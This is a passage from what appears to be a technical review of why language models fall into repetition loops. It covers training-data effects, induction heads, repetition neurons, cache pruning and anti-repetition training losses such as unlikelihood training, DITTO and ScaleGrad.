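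In "the cat sat on the cat", the bigram "the cat" occurs twice, so at each layer there is a 60% chance that the model can attend to neither copy. The weight that position $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j+m_j}{\beta}\right)$$

The product $q_i\cdot k_j$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to position $i$, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The term $m_j$ is $-\infty$ for hidden tokens, which makes their weight zero, and 0 for all other tokens.

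For comparison, the researchers trained models with the same number of random tokens hidden. Each model then used greedy decoding to continue 32-token openings for 128 tokens. The table shows the share of repeated bigrams in the output, with perplexity on human text in brackets.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated phrases hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
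| Wikipedia | 47% (22.0) | 38% (23.5) | 10% (28.3) | 4% |
| Court opinions | 52% (16.1) | 39% (18.9) | 10% (20.7) | 3% |
| Web pages | 74% (80.4) | 63% (91.8) | 25% (107.0) | 5% |

Hiding repeated phrases reduced repetition far more than hiding random tokens. This is stronger evidence than the correlation across sorted data, because all three conditions used the same training texts. Hiding repeated phrases also raised perplexity by 28% to 33%, which means the models became worse at predicting text.

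Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated bigrams from Wikipedia. Almost half the repeats were grammatical, such as articles and conjunctions. About a quarter were words tied to the page's topic, and another quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of". When the researchers hid the earlier occurrence from an ordinary GPT-2, only the topic words became noticeably less probable. The model can predict "of" after "pair" without seeing the phrase earlier in the text, but it needs the earlier mention to predict an unfamiliar general's name. Training therefore rewards the model for copying from earlier text mainly because copying helps it predict such words.

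In the 41.7-billion-token training set described in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), a model could have predicted 31.7% of the tokens by finding an earlier matching bigram and copying what came next. The experiment removed those tokens from the loss, which took away the reward for copying but left the earlier occurrences visible.

### One cause or several

Li and colleagues argue that repetition in the training data accounts for three rival explanations of looping: high-inflow words, the maximum-likelihood objective and self-reinforcement. They tested part of this argument by restricting earlier remedies to repeated words. These remedies included rebalanced encoding, which merges high-inflow pairs into single tokens, and ScaleGrad, which changes the training updates to favour words that have not yet appeared in the text.

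| Training method, Wikipedia data | Share of training words affected | Repeated bigrams in output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 47.1% |
| Merge all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| Merge only high-inflow pairs that repeat within a text | 8.1% | 43.6% |
| Merge randomly chosen high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 52.4% |
| ScaleGrad on all words | 100% | 12.5% |
| ScaleGrad on repeated words only | 19.0% | 17.5% |
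| ScaleGrad on randomly chosen words | 19.0% | 23.0% |

The merging results support the argument. Merging only the repeated pairs achieved two-thirds of the full method's improvement with about a quarter of the words, while merging the same number of random pairs made repetition worse. But the effect is small, since even the full method left 42% of bigrams repeated.

The ScaleGrad results support it less well. Applying the method to repeated words gave 85% of the full improvement, but applying it to random words gave 70%, so targeting repeated words helps, but most of the benefit does not depend on it.

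Repetition dropout trains with maximum likelihood and still produces little repetition, so maximum likelihood need not lead to heavy repetition when the model's attention is restricted. This result is also used to argue that the training objective cannot be the main cause. But ScaleGrad reduced repetition by changing the training updates on the same data. If looping requires both repetitive data and an objective that rewards copying, removing either one will reduce it, and neither experiment can show which is more fundamental.

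Li and colleagues treat self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from ordinary repetition. As evidence, they show that subject words are usually more probable at their second appearance than at their first, and they give examples of a model trained with repetition dropout escaping endless loops. They did not repeat the planted-sentence test on that model, which would have shown directly whether each added copy of a sentence still makes another copy more probable.

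### Duplicate documents

Training data can also be repetitive because the same document appears many times, even if no sentence recurs within it. Such duplicates have quite different effects from repetition within a document. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each, most of them unique and the rest copies of a small set of documents.

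The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of copies. When copies made up 10% of the training tokens and each document appeared about 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did almost as badly on new text as a normal one with 340 million. Hernandez and colleagues offer a rough calculation to explain this. The larger model has an average loss of about 2.0 per token, and one half its size has a loss of about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the duplicates perfectly but becomes as poor as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

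$$0.9\times2.2+0.1\times0=1.98$$

This is slightly better than 2.0, so training favours the exchange. The model cannot memorise the documents from very few copies, and a tiny set of documents takes up little of its capacity, however often the set is repeated.

Duplicates in the training data harmed copying more than general performance. Hernandez and colleagues gave the models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel 11 times in a row and measured how well they predicted it. When 3% of the training data was duplicates, repeated the most damaging number of times, the models copied as badly as normal models a third of their size, while their general performance matched that of models only about 13% smaller. Normal models predict each further copy better than the last, but small models trained with 50% duplicates at the most damaging number of repeats did not improve from one copy to the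 next. They therefore lacked the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured.

The duplicates also weakened the models' induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Repetition within a text strengthens them. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied the share of training passages that contained repeated bigrams. Induction heads became stronger as the share rose, and they did not form when it was only 30%.

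Hernandez and colleagues measured prediction and did not count loops in generated text, so we can't assume that removing duplicate documents would cure looping. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues also measured prediction rather than loops in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). They used more recent training methods and confirmed that the damage peaks at intermediate numbers of copies. At the worst setting, their largest model did no better than one trained without duplicates on two-thirds of the computing power.

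### The same data in different networks

Li and colleagues controlled the data by training their own models, nearly all of them versions of GPT-2. Vera Zúñiga, in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, instead compared 17 finished models, including several types of network that had learned from the same text. The test shows each model only the last two tokens and always takes its top prediction:

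$$x_{t+1}=\arg\max_x\,p(x\mid x_{t-1},x_t)$$

If a model's top prediction after two line breaks is a third, it will keep producing line breaks forever. A token that repeats this way is called a fixed point. Vera Zúñiga started each of 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens and recorded the share that ended at a fixed point. In eight of the models, one fixed point dominated. These eight come from seven model families and were trained on five collections of text.

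The models in the table were all trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. RWKV and Mamba are recurrent networks, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of attending to each earlier token separately.

| Model | Type of network | Starts ending at a fixed point | Starts ending at the most common final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Transformer | 0.458 | 0.453 |
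| RWKV-430M | Recurrent | 0.010 | 0.521 |
| Mamba-370M | Recurrent | 0.010 | 0.823 |
| Pythia-160M | Transformer | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | Transformer | 0.052 | 0.464 |
| RWKV-169M | Recurrent | 0.000 | 0.474 |
| Mamba-130M | Recurrent | 0.000 | 0.573 |

Attention alone cannot explain the difference, because GPT-Neo is also a transformer. Size cannot explain it either, because Pythia kept its dominant fixed point from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, while GPT-Neo lacked one from 125 million to 2.7 billion. The larger GPT-Neo models reached the line break at least as often as most Pythia models but did not stay there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token the models reach, while something about the network or its training determines whether that token follows itself.

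Deduplication made almost no difference. A second version of Pythia was trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed, and its 410-million-parameter model scored 0.427 instead of 0.458, a difference of three starts out of 96. This is weak evidence against an effect of data, because the smaller collection ran out before training ended and the model read about 45% of it twice. Removing duplicate documents also leaves the repetition within each text, which is what Li and colleagues studied.

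The final tokens also provided a test of the inflow theory. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, the most common final token was in the top 10% of tokens by inflow. But when Vera Zúñiga compared it with 50 tokens of similar frequency, that token's inflow was unusually high in only one model. So the models end at common tokens, whether or not other tokens strongly predict them. This agrees with the finding that merging random high-inflow pairs does not help.

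### What the comparison can settle

Vera Zúñiga states that a comparison of finished models cannot refute an experiment that changes the training data. Pythia and GPT-Neo differ in training schedule and many other choices, any of which could explain the gap. Among the models trained on the Pile, Pythia was the only family with a dominant fixed point.

The two-token window is another limitation. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) reports that the share of starts ending at a fixed point fell to zero in four of six models when the window grew to 16 tokens. Adding nine tokens of ordinary text before the starting pair lowered the deduplicated Pythia model's score from 0.427 to 0.016 but raised Falcon3-1B's from 0.214 to 0.979.

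The measure is also a weak guide to generated text. Every path in this test must eventually cycle, so a low score can mean that a model cycles through several tokens instead of repeating one. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) reports that GPT-2 medium has no attracting fixed point in a similar test, but the larger GPT-2 that Holtzman and colleagues studied usually looped under greedy decoding.

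Within these limits, the results are compatible. Li and colleagues found that changing the training data changes how much a model repeats, with the type of network held fixed. Vera Zúñiga found that models trained on the same data still differ in a simple form of repetition. The data may supply patterns worth copying, while the network and its training determine how the model copies them. Repetition dropout fits this view because it leaves the text unchanged but blocks the network's access to part of it. To test this directly, researchers could train several types of network on the same sorted datasets, with the same vocabulary and schedule, and count the loops in their output.

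## Inside the network: parts that copy and parts that stop copying

Repetition dropout reduces repetition by hiding repeated phrases from a network's attention, so some parts of the network must be using those phrases. Researchers look for these parts by recording which ones are active during repetition, then switching them off or amplifying them.

Each layer of a transformer updates the hidden states through attention heads and neurons. An attention head adds a weighted average of information from the tokens so far to the current token's hidden state. A neuron responds to some pattern in the hidden state at a single position and adds a fixed vector there, scaled by its activation. Because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, researchers also study features, which are directions in the hidden state that ideally each represent one thing, such as a topic. They find features with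 a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the hidden state from as few directions as possible.

### How an induction head copies

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A has just appeared again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how an induction head, with help from a head in an earlier layer, makes B more likely to come next:

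1. At every position, the earlier head adds information about the previous token. The position of B now contains the information that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head gives high attention to positions that came right after an earlier A, which means the position of B.
3. The induction head then raises the logit of the token at that position, B.

If the model outputs B, the same steps favour whatever followed B the first time. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head promotes "sat", then "on", and so on through the sentence. The rule works for any pair of tokens, which may be why even random strings became more probable when Xu and colleagues repeated them.

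Each completed copy adds another place where B follows A. Suppose a loop with a unit of $L$ different tokens follows $c$ tokens of ordinary text, and the head gives each matching position $r$ times as much weight as any other. After $n$ copies, the share of its attention on matching positions is about

$$\frac{rn}{rn+c+n(L-1)}$$

With $r=50$, $c=200$ and $L=10$, this share is 19% after one copy, 51% after five and 72% after twenty, and it never exceeds 85%. Self-reinforcement also rises and then levels off. The example is only a rough guide, because real heads can match several recent tokens at once and other parts of the network also affect the probabilities.

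When Olsson and colleagues switched off induction heads in small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. This was strong causal evidence, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on somewhat larger models, which had to learn the pattern in artificial token sequences. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did only slightly better. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. Removing induction heads to stop repetition would therefore also make a model worse at learning patterns from context.

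### A head that suppresses copying

Other attention heads suppress copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one in GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. In response, the head attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

To test this account, the researchers removed everything the head did except this mechanism, and 76.9% of the head's effect on predictions for ordinary web text remained. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the head also worked against induction more strongly than any other head in the model.

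GPT-2 therefore has some parts that promote copying and others that suppress it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory called "induction head toxicity", in which loops arise when induction heads dominate the logits, outweighing the other heads. The suppressing head is consistent with this theory, but McDougall and colleagues did not test whether removing it causes more loops. They found that removing the head's direct effect on the output changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

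Suppression also makes it harder to tell what a part of the network does by removing it, because the output can change by less than the part normally contributes. If researchers remove a head that copies, the suppressing head has less to suppress, which offsets some of the loss. McDougall and colleagues tested GPT-2 on a task where it has to complete a sentence with the right name, and removed the three main heads that copy the name. Later heads partly made up for the loss, and two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation.

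### Neurons that respond to repetition

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active once a loop begins. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron, they compared the average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with the average over the next 30:

$$\Delta=\text{average activation after onset}-\text{average activation before onset}$$

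The neurons with the largest differences were mostly in the last layer, with a second group in the middle layers. Their activation kept rising as the repetition continued.

The researchers then took 100 new looping texts per model and set these neurons to zero from the point where each text had begun to repeat. This removed up to 25% of the loops, or 35% with the best settings, with little increase in perplexity. Setting random neurons to zero was less effective. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that these neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem, but they don't determine what causes the rest.

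Switching a part off can show that it contributes to a loop, but not that it started the loop. A neuron that merely helps the model copy would pass the same test. Hiraoka and Inui selected neurons that respond to repetition, so the initial cause may lie elsewhere.

They also tried to cause loops by adding 1 to the activation of the same neurons, starting 50 tokens into normal texts. More texts then looped, but amplifying random neurons also caused many loops, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the network in general. But in one example, a model writing about kitchen sinks finished its current sentence and then began to copy sentences from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying from the context rather than favouring particular words.

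### What else these parts do

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) measured how much of a model's in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, is lost without these parts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples, then asked it whether a new string followed a pattern, as "XHXH" does and "ZEWF" does not.

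Removing three or more of the model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen for their induction behaviour, lowered the share of patterned strings it recognised by about 75 percentage points. Removing repetition neurons in the last layers lowered it by up to 60 points. Removing those in the middle layers did much less damage and still reduced repetition in generated text, so Doan and colleagues recommend intervening in the middle layers.

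These losses may partly reflect a shift towards answering "no pattern", since removing repetition neurons also made the model better at recognising strings without a pattern. A model that always answered "no pattern" would get all of those strings right and all the patterned ones wrong, even if it could still tell them apart.

### Amplifying learned features

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, applied the same approach to features. They first found the layers that most favoured another "Jack" after "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack". In those layers, they amplified one feature at a time by adding a multiple of its direction $d$ to the hidden state $h$:

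$$h'=h+\lambda d$$

A feature counted as a repetition feature if the output's repetition score reached 0.4. The score is based on the reuse of single tokens, so normal text also scores above zero. The table shows average scores on questions that ask for lists when all the repetition features in one layer are amplified or switched off together.

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features off |
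|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Yao and colleagues chose features that cause repetition when amplified, so the increase from amplification is partly a result of how they selected the features. Many of these features concern names, times or mathematics, so amplifying some of them may simply make the model return to one subject. The results from switching features off are better evidence about ordinary repetition. Switching them off lowered the repetition score on list questions but hardly changed it on ordinary factual questions, where there was less repetition to remove.

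### Natural and induced repetition

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon compared repetition placed in the prompt with loops that Pythia models produce on their own. They gave the model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and had it continue with greedy decoding. It looped in 82% of cases.

For each loop, the researchers prepared two prompts that led to the same repeated text. The natural prompt contained the original opening and everything the model wrote before the loop. The induced prompt contained only two copies of the loop's unit. The model's confidence was high from the beginning after natural prompts, but after induced prompts it started low and rose steeply over the first few copies.

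Some of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the prompts. They kept only openings that led to a loop, so the repeated text was already likely. The induced prompts had no opening that made the repeated text likely.

The attention heads also behaved differently. For each head in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, Mahaut and Franzon estimated whether its output favoured the loop's next token or the most likely alternative:

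- Two heads favoured the loop in both conditions. After natural prompts, they reached full strength only after about two copies, which suggests that a natural loop later also engages the machinery for in-context copying.
- One head supported natural loops strongly but worked slightly against induced ones. Another was active only in induced loops.
- In natural loops, many heads each gave some support and none opposed the loop strongly. In induced loops, most heads had little effect and a few increasingly opposed the repetition.

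Mahaut and Franzon did not switch these heads off, so the results show which heads favour the repeated token but not which ones the loop depends on. Still, if many heads each contribute a little to natural loops, removing a single part may not stop the loops.

### Editing a few neurons in Gemma 4

Researchers at EdgeRunner AI tried to stop loops with very small permanent changes to a model's weights. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* covers four of Google's Gemma 4 models, which often looped when asked for long factual lists. Some were tight loops, and others were list-collapse loops, also called soft loops. In one soft loop, the smallest model, E2B, listed the first 47 of the 88 constellations mostly correctly and then listed Volans 41 times.

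The researchers recorded a looping output from each model and estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the loop's next token. They then edited the most promising neurons and tested the edited models on complete answers. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many small subnetworks, or experts, so they disabled experts in that model instead of editing neurons. The table shows how many outputs looped before and after each edit, first on the prompts used to choose the edit and then on held-out prompts.

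| Model | Edit | Selection prompts, 128 outputs | Held-out prompts, 96 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron inverted, one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons set to zero | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | Three experts disabled | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons set to zero | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

The single neuron in the title is in E2B. Inverting it, so that it counteracted looping, removed all 13 loops on the selection prompts. On held-out prompts, the same edit removed five of six loops but caused three new ones, leaving four. An earlier attempt set E2B's three most loop-promoting neurons to zero. Four loops remained, each stuck on a different constellation, so other neurons could evidently sustain the same failure.

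The evidence is strongest for E4B. Its edit beat all five random edits of the same size, whether or not the model reasoned before answering. The 31B edit did so only with reasoning switched on, and with reasoning off there were almost no loops to remove. The 26B edit was no better than random ones. E2B looped less with its two-neuron edit, but its lists covered 70% of the correct items instead of 80%.

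The held-out test is also narrow. Four of its six prompts were rewordings of the selection prompts, and the other two caused no loops before or after the edits. The results therefore show that the edits still work with reworded prompts and new random seeds, but provide little evidence about other kinds of task.

The method also did not find a stable set of loop neurons. When the researchers analysed six looping outputs per model, the most influential layer never matched the one they had originally identified. For E4B, pairs of outputs from the same prompt shared on average only about 10% of their top 100 neurons. In E2B, the effect on the loop's next token was strongest in layers 13 to 15, but the successful edit was in layers 10 and 12, so the layers that most strongly support the next repeated token are not necessarily the best place to prevent a loop.

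When the models generated 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger ones often fell into a different kind of loop, repeatedly questioning and correcting the same fact, such as the title of one television episode, without reaching a final answer. The edits reduced exact repetition in these outputs but mostly replaced it with continual rewording. The researchers suspect that the models lacked the correct fact, which edits of this kind can't supply.

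### What long repetition does to attention

Models often fail when asked to repeat one word indefinitely and drift into unrelated text, even though they have heads that copy. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced this failure to attention sinks. In many models, the first token of a text acts as a sink, receiving far more attention than its content warrants, which seems to help the model write fluently. The first attention layer marks this token, and a neuron in a later layer then makes its hidden state very large, which attracts attention in the layers that follow.

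Repeating a token many times produces the same mark. Suppose a few prefix tokens come before $n$ copies of one token. The copies all contribute the same vector $v$ to an attention head in the first layer. If the prefix tokens contribute $u$ on average and receive a share $w$ of the attention, the head's output is

$$w\,u+(1-w)\,v$$

As $n$ grows, $w$ shrinks towards zero and the output approaches $v$, which is also the output for a token on its own, since that token can attend only to itself. After enough copies, the first layer can no longer distinguish the repeated token from a token at the start of a text. The network then treats the copies as attention sinks, and its output goes wrong. In Llama 2, switching off a single neuron greatly reduced the abnormal hidden states.

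This argument applies to runs of a single token. In a loop with a longer unit, the head averages over different tokens, so the result need not resemble any one of them. *LoopGuard* explains why such loops can be stable. In many current models, the attention score between two tokens depends on their contents and the distance between them, but not on their absolute positions. If a loop repeats every $P$ tokens, the score $s_{t,i}$ that the token at position $t$ gives to the one at position $i$ is therefore nearly the same one cycle earlier:

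$$s_{t,i}\approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

When attention concentrates on the last few copies, each cycle produces almost the same output as the one before. This explains how an existing loop persists, but not how it started.

The paper also attributes repetition to the key-value cache, which stores a model's computations for earlier tokens for reuse. A complete cache holds the same values the model would otherwise recompute, so it cannot by itself make a loop more stable. The cache can affect repetition when memory is short and the system has to discard some of the stored values. A common policy keeps those for the tokens that have received the most attention, which in a loop may be the repeated ones.

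The proposed method waits until several signs of repetition persist, then deletes the repeated passages from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of older text and some recent text outside the loop. The researchers tested it on two small models with prompts designed to cause loops. Their benchmark is called LoopBench but is unrelated to the LoopBench by Duan and colleagues. The share of outputs that looped was 93.5% to 100% with a complete cache, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% with the method.

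Outputs looped in 99.8% to 100% of cases under the policy that keeps the most-attended tokens, and in 97.2% to 100% under a policy that keeps only the first and most recent tokens, regardless of attention. These small differences are weak evidence that selecting by attention makes loops worse.

The large reduction shows that these loops depend on the model's access to its own earlier copies. Timing mattered too, because pruning the cache throughout generation still left 80% of outputs looping. An output counted as a loop only if it nearly reached the 2,500-token limit, so the reported loop rates do not measure whether the rescued outputs were correct. The full method intervened almost five times per output on average, so on these prompts the models usually began to repeat themselves again after the first copies were removed.

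## Trials of training methods that discourage repetition

Ordinary likelihood training uses teacher forcing, so it never scores a whole text that the model has written. A model can therefore reach a low loss and still produce a hundred copies of one sentence. The loss also depends only on the probability of the true token, not on whether that token ranks first. If the true next word "mat" has probability 0.45 and "cat" has 0.46, the loss is 0.80. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the loss only to 0.78, but greedy decoding then picks "mat" instead of "cat". Welleck and colleagues conclude that the objective itself is a primary cause of repetition.

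Repetition dropout hides repeated phrases from the network without changing this objective. The methods below change the loss or replace it with a reward.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues add a second term to the loss that lowers the probability of chosen tokens, called negative candidates. In the token-level version, the candidates $C_t$ are all earlier tokens in the passage except the true next one. With $p$ for the model's probabilities at step $t$, the loss is

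$$-\log p(x_t)-\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\left(1-p(c)\right)$$

Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and the true next word is "mat". Of the model's four options, only "cat" has already appeared in the text. The model gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 and "mat" a probability of 0.20. With $\alpha=1$, the likelihood term is $-\ln 0.20\approx1.61$ and the new term is $-\ln(1-0.60)\approx0.92$. The table shows how strongly one training step pushes each logit up or down.

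| Word | Probability | Push, likelihood only | Push with unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat (true) | 0.20 | +0.80 | +1.10 |
| cat (already used) | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1.20 |
| sofa | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.075 |
| roof | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.025 |

The extra term doubles the push against "cat". Whenever the used word's probability is above one half, the term also raises "sofa" and "roof", although both are wrong.

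Later papers criticised this side effect. Lin, Han and Joty (2021), in *Straight to the Gradient*, argue that when a used word's probability is above one half, training will even lower the probability of the true word. The example contradicts them. They assume that training shrinks the size of each gradient, but gradient descent follows the gradient's direction, which still favours "mat". Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, make a better objection: when there are several used words, the loss may promote some of them. With $\alpha=1$, this happens to a used word once another has a probability above two-thirds.

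The token-level loss is computed only on true text. For the sequence-level loss, the model continues a 50-token opening with 100 tokens of its own, using greedy decoding. Every token in a repeated n-gram becomes the negative candidate at its position. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 1,500 updates, using the sequence-level loss for about half and the token-level loss for the rest. The table gives seq-rep-4, the share of duplicate 4-grams, on Wikipedia text.

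| Training | Greedy | Beam search | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.442 | 0.523 | 25.6 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 0.283 | 0.336 | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 0.137 | 0.019 | 25.4 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.013 | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.006 | 0.006 | |

Penalising repeats in the model's own text reduced repetition more than penalising already-used words after true text, and it did not raise perplexity. But much of the benefit may come from penalising any generated text, repeated or not. On validation data, penalising a random 10% of the generated tokens lowered the repetition score under greedy decoding from 0.429 to 0.253, while penalising repeats lowered it to 0.130. The random penalty may work because a random tenth of a looping text includes many repeated tokens.

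Crowdworkers compared pairs of continuations and preferred the model trained with both losses over the ordinary model 82% of the time when both used beam search. They preferred the unlikelihood model over nucleus sampling from the ordinary model 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred the unlikelihood model over nucleus sampling 83% of the time.

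The sequence-level loss also reduced repetition in GPT-2 Medium, an existing model, whose score under greedy decoding fell from 0.506 to 0.042. Perplexity fell from 20.8 to 18.5, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia text lowered it further, to 15.8. With sampling, the method can make text less repetitive than human writing. At top-p 0.9, the model trained with both losses scored 0.0007, compared with 0.006 for human text.

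### DITTO: making each copy less likely than the last

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu and colleagues target self-reinforcement directly. Their method, DITTO, creates artificial examples by taking a sentence from the training data and repeating it until the text is 1,536 tokens long. Let $p_{n,l}$ again be the probability of the sentence's $l$-th token when $n$ copies come before it. The loss for that token is

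$$-\log\left(1-\left|p_{n,l}-\lambda\,p_{n-1,l}\right|\right)$$

This loss is lowest when each token's probability is $\lambda$ times its probability in the previous copy. With $\lambda=0.5$, the value used for open-ended text, a token with probability 0.4 in one copy should have probability 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after. Training treats $p_{n-1,l}$ as a constant, so the model cannot reduce the loss by making the earlier copy more likely. Half the updates use this loss, and the other half train on ordinary text.

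The researchers compared DITTO with other methods on the same 750-million-parameter model, using greedy decoding. MAUVE measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the distribution of generated texts matches that of human texts.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.7 | 0.34 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 7.4% | 27.0 | 0.57 |
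| Token- and sequence-level unlikelihood | 7.6% | 0.05% | 26.0 | 0.48 |
| ScaleGrad | 23.0% | 5.2% | 25.8 | 0.74 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.3 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | | |

Combined unlikelihood training removed the most repetition, but its MAUVE score was low. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to generated text that often has little to do with the opening. In one sample, the model continued an opening about a parliamentary debate on the repatriation of dead bodies with text about a railway running "from Brookwood to Brookwood". Raters preferred DITTO's greedy text to this method's in 65% of comparisons and to the ordinary model's in 84%.

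As the researchers added copies of a sentence to the context, another copy became steadily more likely in models trained with unlikelihood training or ScaleGrad, but less likely in models trained with DITTO. This result is partly expected, because DITTO trains on such texts. When training used copies only up to 150 tokens, self-reinforcement gradually returned in longer contexts. In generated text, which is a more independent test, DITTO removed four-fifths of the repeated sentences but only half of the repeated 4-grams, so a model can avoid copying planted sentences and still repeat phrases.

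The results depend on the exact form of the loss. A margin version was zero whenever a copy's probability was at or below $\lambda$ times that of the previous copy. The model minimized this loss by cutting the probability of any repeated sentence to almost zero after a single occurrence, whatever its earlier probability. The standard loss also penalizes drops below the target. If the previous probability is 0.4 and the target is 0.2, dropping to zero gives a loss of $-\ln 0.8\approx0.22$. With the margin version, the share of repeated 4-grams was slightly lower, at 19.3%, but MAUVE fell to 0.66. Perplexity hardly changed, which again shows that it is a poor measure of generated text.

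### Giving new or rare tokens more weight

Diversity re-weighting changes how much each token counts in the loss, much as keyframe re-weighting does for moments of change in driving. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, applied it to chatbots that gave bland answers. In their training data, 14% of replies began with "i", but 72% of their model's test replies did. Their most reliable version counts how often each token $i$ occurs in the model's own replies, $f_i$, and multiplies that token's loss by

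$$w_i=1-\frac{f_i}{\max_j f_j}$$

The weights are then rescaled to average 1. The most frequent token has a weight of zero, and rare tokens have the largest weights.

On film subtitles, distinct-2 rose from 8.6% to 20.5%, but this measure, pooled over many replies, reflects mode collapse more than looping. Raters of Twitter replies preferred the re-weighted model in 39% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 22%, with ties in the rest. The method made training less stable and gave no consistent benefit when the researchers used it from the beginning instead of as a final refinement.

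ScaleGrad, the method of Lin and colleagues, bases the weight on the passage instead of overall frequency. Before computing the loss, it multiplies the probability of every token that is new to the passage by a number $\gamma$ below 1, then rescales. If $P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{used}}$ are the total probabilities of new and used tokens, a new token $v$ counts as having probability

$$\tilde p(v)=\frac{\gamma\,p(v)}{\gamma P_{\text{new}}+P_{\text{used}}}$$

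A used token has the same denominator but no $\gamma$ in the numerator, so training has to raise new tokens to compensate for the factor. In the original example with "mat", "sofa", "roof" and "cat", only "cat" is a used word. With $\gamma=0.2$, the loss uses a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.50 for "mat" and 0.21 instead of 0.05 for "cat", so it pushes "cat" down about four times as strongly as usual.

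The formula also implies that if the true text continues with a used token half the time, a model that minimizes the loss gives used tokens a total probability of only 0.17. ScaleGrad therefore amounts to a repetition penalty stored in the model's weights, equivalent to subtracting $\ln 5\approx1.6$ from the logit of every used token. Self-contrastive training is similar, but its penalty comes from the logits of an early version of the model.

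On Wikipedia text, ScaleGrad reduced the share of repeated 3-grams from 42% to 14%, compared with 29% for token-level unlikelihood and 4% in human text. It raised perplexity from 13.2 to 14.2, while unlikelihood raised it to 16.1. An increase is expected with ScaleGrad because it trains the model to underestimate the probability of words already used.

### Contrastive training

Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, trace looping to the hidden states. In GPT-2, they found cosine similarities above 0.95 between the final hidden states of different tokens in a sentence. They argue that such similar vectors naturally lead the model to produce the same tokens at different steps. Their method, SimCTG, adds a loss that pushes the vectors apart. For $T$ tokens with hidden states $h_i$ and cosine similarity $s$, it is

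$$\frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\max\left(0,\;\rho-1+s(h_i,h_j)\right)$$

With a margin $\rho$ of 0.5, a pair adds to the loss only if its similarity is above 0.5.

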